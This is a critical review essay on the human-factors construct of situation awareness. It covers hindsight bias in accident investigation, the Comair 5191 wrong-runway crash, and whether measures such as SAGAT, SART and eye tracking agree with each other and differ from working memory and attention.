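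The other is an inquest into the deaths of three British soldiers whom an American fighter jet bombed by mistake in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the crew had lost "situational awareness" and had mistaken another village for their target. Coroners in England establish how people died and may not decide who is legally liable, so he did not find that anyone had breached a duty. The finding about the village is far more useful than the one about situational awareness, because someone can ask how the crew came to pick the wrong village. Saying that they had lost situational awareness adds nothing to this, except perhaps a hint that the fault was theirs.

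A third case, from the 2016 editorial, fits Dekker's argument better. Two US Navy F/A-18s collided over the Pacific in September 2014. Searchers never found one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan Poloski, and both aircraft sank in very deep water. A vice admiral said Poloski should have exercised more situational awareness, which here meant looking outside as well as at his instruments. Poloski's aunt, a retired trial lawyer, objected that the Navy had reached this conclusion without examining either jet. Dekker tells the story largely from her side. Even so, a look outside might have helped either pilot avoid the other, so the admiral's remark doesn't explain why the collision happened or why Poloski was responsible for it.

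### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for it in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence saying that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

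These are the average estimates for the war from one set of students, with 20 in each group.

| Outcome | Students who did not know the outcome | Students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which allowed 24 comparisons of this kind. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. An increase of that size can reverse a verdict. Suppose a Gurkha commander should have prepared for defeat if its chance was at least 40 percent. Someone relying on the first group's estimate would excuse him, while someone relying on the second group's would blame him.

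The reported outcome also affected which facts the students judged relevant. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who had heard no outcome. This result bears most directly on situation awareness, which is knowledge of the *relevant* elements of a situation. If the outcome changes which facts seem relevant, it also changes what the operator seems to have been unaware of.

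Trying to disregard the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 more students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He then asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who had not known what happened. Of these 94, those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. An investigator deciding what a pilot should have foreseen has much the same task as the students who knew an outcome and guessed for others who didn't.

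An accident investigator has advantages that the students in Fischhoff's experiments lacked, including weeks of work and a flight recorder. Learning from an outcome also isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff accepted that someone who has seen several similar wars may properly revise his estimate when he hears how another one ended. An investigator may likewise learn from a crash that a junction confuses pilots, but she would be wrong to assume that the crew should already have known it.

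The effect is well known, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study's second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication, from 2024, has the same subject and reports its main result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe the same sample.

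Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), draws on a much wider literature that has found the bias in many experimental and real settings. It reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. An investigator's promise to keep hindsight in mind therefore probably does little to reduce the bias.

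### Two of Dekker's claims

Dekker writes that 85 percent of the reports that Australian investigators produced in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. He cites the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Human Factors in Fatal Aircraft Accidents* (1996). The Bureau released this study in April 1996 and it covers only fatal accidents, so the 85 percent cannot be a share of all the reports produced that year. Even a correct count would not show how often investigators gave lost awareness as a cause, since a report can mention lost awareness in order to rule it out. The Bureau also prefaced the study with a statement that its reports are not intended to imply blame or liability.

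The other claim concerns Comair flight 5191. Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a controller in Lexington, Kentucky, told the crew to take off from runway 22. They lined up on runway 26, which was only 3,500 feet long, and ran off the end. The captain and 48 others died, but the first officer survived with serious injuries. According to Dekker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, combined complacency and situation awareness "in all their circularity" to explain the accident.

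The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives a different probable cause, which is that the pilots failed to use available cues and aids to identify where they were during the taxi, and failed to check that they were on the correct runway before taking off. It lists as contributing factors the pilots' irrelevant conversation, "which resulted in a loss of positional awareness", and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. Neither "complacency" nor "situation awareness" appears in the probable cause or in the 28 findings.

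Dekker could fairly reply that "positional awareness" is situation awareness under a narrower name. But the explanation isn't circular, because the evidence for the conversation is the cockpit recording, not the crash. A different objection is that the conversation, which lasted about 40 seconds, ended 37 seconds before the aeroplane stopped at the wrong runway and nearly two minutes before it turned onto it. The conversation could have made the pilots miss a sign on the way, but the NTSB was more confident of its effect in the probable cause, where it "resulted in" the loss of positional awareness, than in the findings, where it "likely contributed". A stronger case would need data on how often crews chat while taxiing and still reach the right runway.

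ALPA, the American pilots' union, also used the term, making "Situational Awareness" the first topic under human performance in its submission on the accident.

Investigators can also blame a crew without mentioning awareness, and pilots could be accused of negligence long before they talked about situation awareness. In a press release, the NTSB's chairman said, "This accident was caused by poor human performance" (NTSB, 2007). Dekker himself had earlier described the 1994 crash of a military helicopter in Scotland, which killed 29 people. An official inquiry found the two dead pilots grossly negligent, and according to the newspaper account he quotes, nobody looked seriously into a history of uncommanded control movements in such helicopters. The British government set the finding aside in 2011.

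### The replies

Evan Byrne, who led the NTSB's human performance group on the Comair accident, defended the term in a 2015 commentary on Endsley's article. By then he was chief of the NTSB division responsible for human performance, though he was giving his own views. He pointed to the term's use in pilot training, controllers' procedures, guidance for mechanics and rules on cockpit instruments. He thought it had spread because it is intuitive, applies to real work, and lets people know at once what a discussion is about.

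This doesn't answer Dekker, whose objection is that the term is easy to grasp and embrace. The term causes trouble when an investigator offers no further explanation, but Byrne's own work shows how a vague term can be harmless when the details follow. In *Flight Crew Performance* (2007), his presentation to the NTSB on Lexington, he said that distraction had probably contributed to a loss of positional awareness. He then listed the signs, markings and cockpit aids that the crew could have used. He also described confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief and give less weight to what contradicts it, as a reason their mistake could have persisted.

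Another of Byrne's examples supports Dekker's argument. FAA standards for flight tests required an applicant to be able to state the current situation at any time, including weather, terrain, traffic and fuel. This requirement made awareness an official duty for pilots, which is the change Dekker warned about, and a lawyer could quote it against any pilot who misread a fuel gauge. It isn't hindsight, though, because the FAA wrote it before any particular accident.

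The Lexington crash gives some support to Endsley's reply that the construct helps improve design and doesn't imply blaming the operator. The NTSB's findings recommend moving map displays, runway alerts and better surface markings because they would improve pilots' awareness of where they are. *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191* lists four safety issues, and only one is about what pilots do on the flight deck. Yet the NTSB's statement of probable cause includes only the pilots' failures, so the NTSB used the idea of awareness both to recommend better equipment and to fault the crew.

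Defenders can also reply that misusing a concept doesn't make it invalid. For example, prosecutors have sometimes told juries that if one person in a million would match a DNA sample by chance, a matching defendant has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. This is a fallacy, because about 60 people would match in a country of 60 million, but it doesn't make DNA profiling invalid. The reply is sound, but it gives researchers no reason to ignore the misuse. DNA analysts have had to learn to state their results in ways that juries are less likely to misread.

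### An ethical objection and a scientific one

"The crew lost situation awareness" can convey four different claims, and Dekker's two objections apply to different ones.

| Claim about the Comair crew | What bears on it |
|---|---|
| They did not know which runway they were on | They had set their heading markers for runway 22, and they started the take-off on runway 26 |
| They could have known | Signs, runway markings and a heading 39 degrees away from the markers |
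| A careful crew would have known | How other crews do with the same signs, lights and workload |
| They deserve blame | A moral or legal judgement |

The first claim, about awareness, seems to be true. Hindsight mostly distorts the third claim, because it makes the missed cue look obvious. Two other crews took off from runway 22 within a few minutes of the Comair flight starting to taxi, which is some evidence that the route was not very confusing. But if each crew had a 10 percent chance of lining up on the wrong runway, there would still be an 81 percent chance that both got it right.

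The scientific objection is that judgements of awareness depend on the outcome. Researchers could test this with Fischhoff's design. They would give experienced investigators the same cockpit transcript up to the same moment, tell half that the flight crashed and half that it landed safely, and ask everyone to rate the crew's awareness. A large difference between the two groups' ratings would show that judgements after accidents that a crew lost awareness are unreliable. It would not show that freeze probes are unreliable, because testers fix the questions in advance. The experts who help write the questions may have old accidents in mind, but every operator gets the same questions, so this can't favour the ones who turn out to do well. Hindsight alone doesn't undermine these scores, so it can't invalidate the construct as a whole.

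The ethical objection needs different evidence, because Dekker has to show that the term leads to more blame than the words people would otherwise use, and that this harm outweighs whatever designers gain from it. Three cases can't show that. Researchers could give mock jurors accounts of an accident that differ only in whether the investigator concludes that the pilot "lost situation awareness" or "did not notice the sign", and ask how much he was at fault. If the first wording produced harsher judgements, Dekker would have a good reason to keep it out of reports, however valid the construct was. A more accurate test of awareness might even lead to more blame by giving prosecutors better evidence.

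The construct could also help the accused. Dekker wrote that he would like its champions to defend a practitioner accused of losing situation awareness, and that he didn't know whether anybody could. One possible defence would be to put 20 qualified crews in a simulator with the same signs, lighting and workload as the accused had, stop it when they line up, and ask which runway they are on. If 14 crews gave the wrong answer, a court would have strong evidence that the accused had made an ordinary mistake in a confusing place. If only one did, the evidence would help the prosecution. The test would work only if the crews didn't know its purpose, which would be difficult to ensure after a well-known accident.

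### Reports that do without the term

In the 2016 editorial, Dekker proposed that an investigation should start, rather than end, with the gap between what was available to an operator and what the operator observed. The investigator would ask what people were trying to do and why it made sense to look where they looked. Dekker thought the investigator would soon find the term "situation awareness" unnecessary. Part of the NTSB's record of the Comair flight could be set out in this way.

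| Time | Available to the crew | What they were doing | What they probably expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:04:33 | Holding position sign and surface markings | Stopping the aeroplane; the first officer then welcomes the passengers and finishes a checklist | To be at runway 22, after what the first officer had called "a short taxi" |
| 6:05:58 | Heading of about 266 degrees, with the markers at 227 | The captain hands control to the first officer | To be on runway 22, which both had named in the briefing |
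| 6:06:16 | No runway lights | The first officer calls this "weird" and the captain agrees | Some lights to be out, since the first officer had seen lights out "all over the place" on an earlier night |

Missing lights fitted what the first officer had already seen at this airport, although the remark "weird" in the last row looks in hindsight like the moment when the pilots should have stopped. *A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident* (Nelson, 2008) adds that the view down the runway had at first given an illusion of some lights. Eight seconds after the remark, the captain called 100 knots. Nelson explains that above this speed pilots abandon a take-off only for an engine failure, a fire or an aircraft that seems unsafe or unable to fly. An investigator who knows this can ask for a runway alert that sounds before the take-off begins, but she could not have worked out that timing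 from "loss of awareness".

The method doesn't remove hindsight, because the crash influences which rows she includes. Nelson, who had worked on safety for the pilots' union and wrote his thesis under Dekker, emphasized that construction had left the airport's signs inconsistent with the crew's charts. The NTSB concluded that the pilots hadn't needed the missing information to find the runway. Both wrote after the accident, and a writer can select facts to excuse a crew as easily as to blame it. A colleague who has seen the record only up to the hold line could choose the rows for that part of the flight.

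Changing the vocabulary also can't supply missing evidence. The third column records only what the pilots did. Nobody tracked their eyes, so the table can't show whether either of them looked at the heading display. The investigator should report that as unknown instead of writing that they "failed to monitor" it.

She loses an easy way to compare accidents. Dekker himself warned in 2002 that people who stay with the details of one event learn little of value beyond it, which is why his method ends by describing the event in psychological concepts. For Lexington, that description might be that the crew kept to one interpretation while evidence against it accumulated. This is more informative than "lost situation awareness", and it distinguishes them from a crew that falls behind because it is trying to follow every change. But an airline with hundreds of reports to sort may still want a broader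 heading for all the cases in which pilots did not know something they needed to know. "Situation awareness" can serve as that heading, provided that the entry under it also records whether the information was available to the pilots.

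## Whether different measures of situation awareness agree

A test score has to measure something, whereas a heading for sorting accident reports only has to be convenient. Agreement with a different test of the same thing is one sign that a score does measure it. If two thermometers in the same room read 15 and 30 degrees, at least one is wrong.

Disagreement between measures can also change what people build. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* notes that military systems under test often have to maintain or improve operators' awareness, but testers have no single standard way to measure it. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment in which a dispersed team planned a task by voice alone, by video or over a data link. SAGAT scores fell as communication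 got richer, so a designer who relied on them would have chosen voice alone. Stanton and colleagues attributed the fall to the richer equipment holding more of the information, which left people with less to remember. A real-time probe, which lets people look things up, might have favoured the data link.

### Thirty-eight tools

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of reviews by Laura Moens and colleagues in *Human Factors*. They found 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 separate studies and 38 measurement tools. For most of the tools, evidence about whether they work was limited.

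| Type of measure | Agreement with other types | Consistency of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | Mostly no significant correlation with probes | Good for two little-used questionnaires; no evidence for SART |
| Observer ratings | One scale correlated with SAGAT among 14 infantry participants | Mixed, and often lower for awareness than for other skills |
| Probes | Weak or no correlation with self-ratings; some correlations with eye movements and brain activity | Little evidence for SAGAT; none for real-time probes |
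| Physiological measures | Eye movements correlated with SAGAT in 4 studies out of 10; brain activity correlated with probes in all 3 | No figures |

Observer ratings come mostly from hospitals, where a trained observer scores a surgeon or nurse on several skills, including awareness. Researchers have usually checked these scales against other rating scales. For example, scores on a scale for urological surgeons correlated strongly with scores on a scale for surgeons in general. This is weak evidence, because two similar scales can share the same faults. Observers also tend to agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication, probably because what a surgeon knows is harder to observe than what she says.

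The result for eye movements, 4 studies out of 10, is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a study counted if at least one eye measure correlated with SAGAT scores. Researchers can take many measures from one recording, such as how often and for how long people look at something. If a study tested five independent measures that had nothing to do with awareness, it would still have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one significant correlation at the usual 5 percent level.

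The studies that measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) are more promising, but there are only three. Such measures are attractive because they don't require halting the task, as Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. Their study recorded EEG from 29 people and blood flow in the brain from 24. In a sample of 24, a correlation of 0.40 across people would be compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to about 0.7, so establishing agreement will take more than one study of this size.

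### Why self-ratings and probes diverge

Endsley compared self-ratings with probes in a 2020 meta-analysis. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and probe scores, though some found moderate correlations. Results for two related military questionnaires were inconsistent. The one clear exception was a questionnaire for uneventful tasks, which correlated with SAGAT probe scores in a train-driving simulator.

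Small samples explain some of the failures to find a significant correlation between self-ratings and probes. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study with 20 participants would have only about a one in four chance of finding it significant. But Endsley found no significant correlation across the studies either, so any correlation is probably weak.

Her explanation is that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload, not their awareness. The best evidence about confidence comes from a study that used QUASA, which records both whether people answer factual questions correctly and how confident they are. People who gave more accurate answers tended to rate their awareness lower on SART, while people who were more confident rated it higher. This is only one study, but it shows what SART might be measuring instead of awareness, which a low correlation with SAGAT can't show. Success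 may also affect the ratings, because operators who were lucky may conclude afterwards that they must have known what was going on.

Workload affects SART scores partly because of how testers calculate them. They usually take the operator's rating of her understanding, subtract her rating of the demand on her attention, and add her rating of the supply. If she rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, her score is 3. If she had rated demand at 4, her score would have been 5, although she understood the situation no better.

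This formula should make SART scores fall as workload rises, but some of the studies Endsley reviewed found that they rose, perhaps because people who work harder also report giving the task more attention. Awareness itself seems to fall as workload rises. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of about 20 percent among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Self-ratings that rise with workload would therefore disagree with measures of what people know.

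Endsley's explanation is probably right about SART. But Endsley invented SAGAT, so she has an interest in concluding that the other test is at fault, and as Cronbach and Meehl warned, a low correlation alone doesn't show which test is bad. Independent evidence that SAGAT is sound would help.

### Whether a test agrees with itself

A test that gives erratic scores can't agree closely with any other measure, so researchers should check how consistent each test is before comparing it with others. Psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the rest, and close to zero when doing well on one question is unrelated to doing well on the others. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scale.

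There is little evidence of this kind for SAGAT. One of the reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* looked for it in five studies and found it in two, where it was favourable but of low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. On a ten-question test, those two values would correspond to average correlations between questions of about 0.06 and 0.21.

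A reliability (alpha) of 0.373 limits how closely the probe test can correlate with any other. The expected correlation between two tests of the same thing is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A self-rating questionnaire for nursing students had an alpha of 0.76, so even if it measured exactly what the probes did, the expected correlation would be only about 0.53. Adding questions raises reliability, but the probe test would need nearly seven times as many questions of the same kind to reach 0.80.

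A low alpha could also occur because the questions are about different things. A nurse may not know how much fluid is left in the drip because she is watching the patient's breathing closely. Her answers would then be inconsistent, but each could accurately measure what she knew. Endsley could reasonably say that her definition does not require a person who knows one fact to know another.

If that defence is right and knowing one fact has little to do with knowing another, a total score doesn't measure a single underlying quantity. The total may still be useful, as an average of someone's chemistry and French marks can be. Moens and colleagues advise testers not to combine SAGAT scores across the three levels or across halts. Testers who follow this advice will have several scores, none of which measures the operator's situation awareness as a whole.

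Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking two differently worded questions about the same fact. If the nurse's two answers about the drip agree with each other but not with her answers about breathing, the test is measuring separate pieces of knowledge. If her two answers about the drip don't agree either, her scores depend mostly on luck.

### How often a measure detects a difference

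Defenders of SAGAT rely more on sensitivity, which is how often a measure detects a difference in awareness that researchers expected, for example between an old display and a new one. In a second meta-analysis, published in 2021, Endsley calculated that SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 percent.

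These results favor SAGAT and would be hard to explain if its scores were pure noise. But the terms "as intended" and "expected" both need closer examination.

Using SAGAT as intended meant halting the scenario, analysing the answers by level or by question, and having a large enough sample. The halts are part of the technique, so it would be unfair to judge SAGAT by studies that left them out. But a large sample makes any measure better at detecting differences, and analysing each question separately gives researchers more chances of finding one. With 12 independent questions and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 46 percent chance of at least one significant difference when nothing has changed. If one such difference was enough for a study to count as a success, the 94 percent is partly due to the number of tests. The figures also imply that SAGAT succeeded in about 80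 percent of the other 88 studies, so leaving them out raised the success rate only moderately.

To judge whether a study found the expected difference, a reviewer has to decide what the theory predicted. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the prediction could easily have been either a rise or a fall, since awareness rose where Endsley's earlier work suggested it would fall. A reviewer who classifies studies after reading their results may count either outcome as a success. She could avoid this by having colleagues read only the methods of each study and write down the predicted difference.

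The percentage also depends on which studies get published. Suppose researchers run 200 experiments in which awareness really does differ, and a measure detects the difference in 120 of them. If they publish all 120 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures, a reviewer of the published studies will report a sensitivity of 86 percent (120 of 140), when the true figure is 60 percent. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) made a related objection to Endsley's results on performance. They argued that selecting findings because they are statistically significant exaggerates effect sizes.

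Even a perfect sensitivity score would not show what SAGAT is sensitive to, because scores on a test of memory for the display might also improve when the display gets clearer. And a test that showed a difference every time would score 100 percent, so researchers also need experiments in which awareness should stay the same, to check whether the measure does too.

The comparison with SPAM is also weakened because the two percentages come from different sets of studies, which may have been designed to detect differences of different sizes. The reviews do give other reasons to prefer SAGAT. SPAM scores correlate with workload, and operators can delay answering a question until they are less busy, when they are likely to do best. SPAM made performance or workload worse in 6 of the 15 studies that tested for this, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. These results contradict the common suspicion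 that SAGAT is more disruptive because it halts the task, although de Winter and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which SAGAT's interruptions harmed performance.

Moens and colleagues conclude that SAGAT has the strongest evidence and may be the best choice at present. They also acknowledge that the evidence for its validity all comes through two reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, but Endsley alone decided how to classify those studies.

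### Measuring awareness from eye movements

De Winter and colleagues doubt that SAGAT should be the standard. They list six problems with freeze probes, and the most serious involve memory. People forget things while they answer, and in one driving experiment they lost information during the 14 seconds they took to report it. They may also act on things they can't consciously recall, as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. And blanking the screen removes the displays that operators rely on to hold information. The other problems are that pauses cut people off from the task, may alter how they perform when it resumes, and miss whatever happens between one pause and the next.

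They proposed measuring awareness continuously, by recording whether people look at the right thing at the right time. Eye movements have to be compared with the surroundings, because a driver whose eyes move around a lot may be well aware of a busy street, but the same movements on an empty road could mean that he is distracted.

To test the idea, they used data from 86 university students who had watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The pointers moved randomly, some faster than others, and the students had to press the space bar whenever one crossed a marked threshold. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew on paper where each pointer had been.

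Each student got three scores. The performance score was the share of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second. The eye score was the share of crossings for which the student looked at the dial within half a second. The freeze-probe score was the share of dials for which the student drew the pointer on the correct side of the threshold.

| Measure | Correlation with performance |
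|---|---|
| Eye score, comparing students | 0.78 |
| Eye score, comparing individual crossings | 0.31 |
| Freeze-probe score, comparing students | 0.20 |

De Winter and colleagues concluded that eye movements were the more effective way to measure situation awareness. But the 0.78 correlation is partly to be expected, because the eye score and the performance score are about the same crossings in the same one-second window, and it is hard to respond to a dial without looking at it. Looking wasn't strictly necessary, since the students pressed the bar for 28 percent of the crossings they hadn't looked at, compared with 61 percent of those they had. They may have seen some pointers from the corner of an eye or pressed at the right moment by chance. Even so, the eye score comes close to measuring a part of the performance it is supposed to predict. De Winter and colleagues make the same complaint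 about a study in which SAGAT scores predicted how well drivers anticipated hazards.

The freeze probe also had little chance of doing well. The students drew the pointer on the correct side 57.7 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. With 42 dials and an average that low, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points between students, and the actual standard deviation was 8.6. Comparing the squares of these numbers suggests that luck accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variation in scores. A measure that noisy could hardly correlate above about 0.46 with anything, so the observed correlation of 0.20 is weak evidence of how a good freeze probe would have done.

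The pointers also moved randomly, so the students had no meaning to comprehend and almost no way to predict what would happen next. When they had to say which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1 percent of the time, close to the one in six expected from guessing. An air traffic controller, by contrast, remembers aircraft partly because she knows where they are going. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task, but point out that SAGAT questions are often just as simple as theirs.

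Like any eye-tracking measure, the eye score measures situation assessment, not situation awareness. Drivers sometimes look straight at a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it. De Winter and colleagues recognize this problem, which is a strong reason not to replace questions with gaze measures. But gaze may be a useful supplement. In a 2010 study of air traffic control, people who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft did better both at the task and on SAGAT.

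### One construct or several

Two interpretations fit most of this evidence. Endsley's is that situation awareness is one thing, SAGAT measures it well, and measures that disagree with SAGAT are poor. The other is that the scores don't reflect a single construct. In that case, self-ratings would measure confidence, observer ratings would measure visible teamwork, eye trackers would measure attention, and freeze probes would measure what people can remember.

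Moens and colleagues lean towards the rival reading even though they recommend SAGAT. They call situation awareness a "context-dependent meta-construct" and say that every measure of it assumes a theory of what it is. They therefore advise testers to decide which idea of awareness they need and then choose a tool to match. This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants to train its nurses. As a defence of the construct, however, it has the same weakness as the operational view, because disagreement between tools could never count against the construct.

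The rival reading has the stronger argument about the name. A questionnaire that mainly measures confidence shouldn't share a label with a test of knowledge, and calling its results "rated awareness" would be clearer. But this doesn't show anything wrong with the narrower construct of what an operator knows, because there was never much reason to expect confidence and knowledge to agree.

Freeze probes and real-time probes should agree, since both check people's answers against the facts. Moens and colleagues report how sensitive each is, but not how well the two correlate. Researchers could find out with a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, which measures at least two constructs by at least two methods. They might give the same controllers both probes, and measure workload by questionnaire and by performance on a second task. If the two probes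 correlated at 0.60 and neither correlated above 0.20 with workload, that would be good evidence that both measure the same body of knowledge. If the probes correlated at 0.10, while real-time scores correlated at 0.50 with workload, the two probes would not be measuring the same thing. Remembering where an aircraft is and being able to find it quickly would then need separate names, and a designer would have to decide which the job requires.

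## Whether situation awareness differs from attention, working memory and expertise

Even if two probes of situation awareness agree closely, both could be measuring something psychologists had already named. A controller who can tell an experimenter that aircraft D is climbing must have looked at D (attention), kept what she saw in mind (working memory), known from experience what it meant (expertise), and had enough time to do all this (workload). The objection is that these four concepts may already cover everything "situation awareness" refers to.

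In 1995, Sarter and Woods more or less accepted that situation awareness does not differ from attention, working memory and expertise, calling the term a label. Parasuraman and colleagues disagreed in 2008. Researchers have two ways to test whether it differs.

### Overlap and added value

Discriminant validity is the degree to which awareness scores differ from scores on tests of other constructs. If awareness scores correlate almost perfectly with scores on a memory test, the awareness test is probably measuring memory. Awareness scores have incremental validity if they improve a prediction of performance that already uses a rival measure, such as the memory test. Researchers report the improvement as a change in R-squared, the share of the variation in performance that a set of scores accounts for.

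Suppose controllers take a memory test and an awareness test and then handle simulated traffic. Memory scores correlate 0.50 with performance, so memory alone gives an R-squared of 0.25. The table shows three invented results for the awareness test.

| Awareness with performance | Awareness with memory | R-squared, memory only | R-squared, both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
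| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the last row, awareness scores correlate with performance only as much as their overlap with memory would produce (0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30), so they add nothing to a prediction based on memory. In the middle row, awareness scores do improve the prediction, even though the overlap is the same. A high correlation with memory therefore isn't enough to show that an awareness test is useless.

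The order in which the variables enter the regression also matters. In the middle row, a researcher who entered awareness first would get an R-squared of 0.25, and memory would add only 0.06. If Endsley is right that memory helps performance largely by helping people stay aware, memory should add little once awareness is in the equation, whereas a sceptic should expect awareness to add little once memory is in. Researchers who want to choose between these views should run the analysis in both orders.

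A small gain in prediction from adding a second test may not mean that the test measures anything new. Suppose the second test is another version of the memory test, each version has a reliability of 0.70, and memory itself correlates 0.60 with performance. One version gives an R-squared of 0.252, and the two together give 0.296. The second version adds about 4 percentage points only because two imperfect tests measure memory better than one.

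### Working memory

Cak, Say and Misirlisoy (2020), in *Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots' situation awareness*, had 36 professional pilots fly a difficult simulated flight and questioned them with both freeze probes and real-time probes. Çak's doctoral thesis of the same title (2011) gives fuller figures. Çak measured working memory by having the pilots do sums while trying to remember a series of letters. Their memory scores correlated 0.74 with their scores on 13 freeze-probe questions.

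That correlation is uncomfortably high for SAGAT. If the freeze probe had a reliability of 0.70, memory scores would account for nearly four-fifths of its variation that wasn't noise. With only 36 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.86. The overlap may therefore be smaller, but it is unlikely to be trivial. Çak took the result as support for his hypothesis that freeze probes suit the working-memory component of awareness, but a critic could take it as evidence that they measure working memory instead of awareness.

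Memory had a weaker relation to the real-time scores (0.34), and it no longer predicted them once Çak allowed for attention and experience. Çak and colleagues reported that the two kinds of awareness score were not correlated, and concluded that testers should use both to get a comprehensive measure. In the thesis, better scores on one tended to go with better scores on the other, but the correlation (0.28) wasn't statistically significant. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.56, so the result doesn't show whether the two kinds of score measure the same thing.

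By contrast, Endsley rejected the claim that SAGAT scores depend on working memory in her 2021 meta-analysis. One reason to take her view seriously is that people in her 1995 tests could still answer questions five or six minutes after the simulation stopped, whereas information held only in working memory usually fades within seconds unless rehearsed.

Both findings could be right. Remembering letters while doing sums takes concentration, so the pilots who did it well may have taken in more of the flight, rather than remembered it better while they answered. Researchers could check by making some pilots wait several minutes before the questions. If pilots with poor memory scores do worse because they forget more while answering, they should fall further behind as the wait gets longer. If they do worse because they took in less during the flight, the gap should stay about the same.

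Working memory may also matter more for beginners than for experts. Sohn and Doane (2004), in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, found that spatial working memory was the best predictor of novice pilots' scores on awareness tasks, but not of experts'. Gutzwiller and Clegg (2013) found that working memory was related to projection (Level 3) but not to perception (Level 1), whereas Sulistyawati and colleagues (2011) found that pilots' perception was closely related to their spatial working memory. These two studies tested different people on different tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they give little support to any simple rule about which level of awareness relies on working memory.

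An experiment that interferes with memory is better evidence of cause and effect than any of these correlations. In 2010 Johannsdottir and Herdman gave experienced drivers extra memory tasks in a driving simulator, and the drivers' comprehension of the traffic (Level 2) got worse. So a shortage of working memory can reduce situation awareness, which means the two are connected but not the same thing, since a cause is distinct from its effect.

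### Attention and workload

A pilot who checked his fuel gauge a minute ago is no longer paying attention to it, but he still knows roughly how much fuel he has. Awareness at a given moment is therefore different from attention at that moment. It is harder to tell whether awareness scores measure anything beyond how well a person can direct his attention.

Çak measured two abilities of this kind, inhibition and divided attention. He tested inhibition with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. He measured divided attention by how much pilots' reactions slowed when they also had to listen to different sounds in each ear. Neither ability helped to predict freeze-probe scores. Both helped to predict real-time scores, but the evidence for inhibition is weak, because its own correlation with those scores (0.28) wasn't significant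 and it became a significant predictor only alongside the other predictors.

The result on divided attention has a simple explanation. Pilots have to answer real-time probes while flying, so those who are better at doing two things at once will answer sooner even if they know no more about the flight than the others.

Özcan, Çakır and Say (2013), in *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise*, studied simulator pilots in a similar way and compared them with professionals. The simulator pilots' awareness was related to expertise and inhibition, but not to working memory or divided attention. Their freeze-probe results also didn't match the professionals', although the two groups had similar abilities and experience. Özcan and colleagues thought this was probably because simulator pilots practise less systematically. They may be right, but they offered this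 explanation after the fact, and the mismatch is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a correlation of 0.74 from one group of 36 people.

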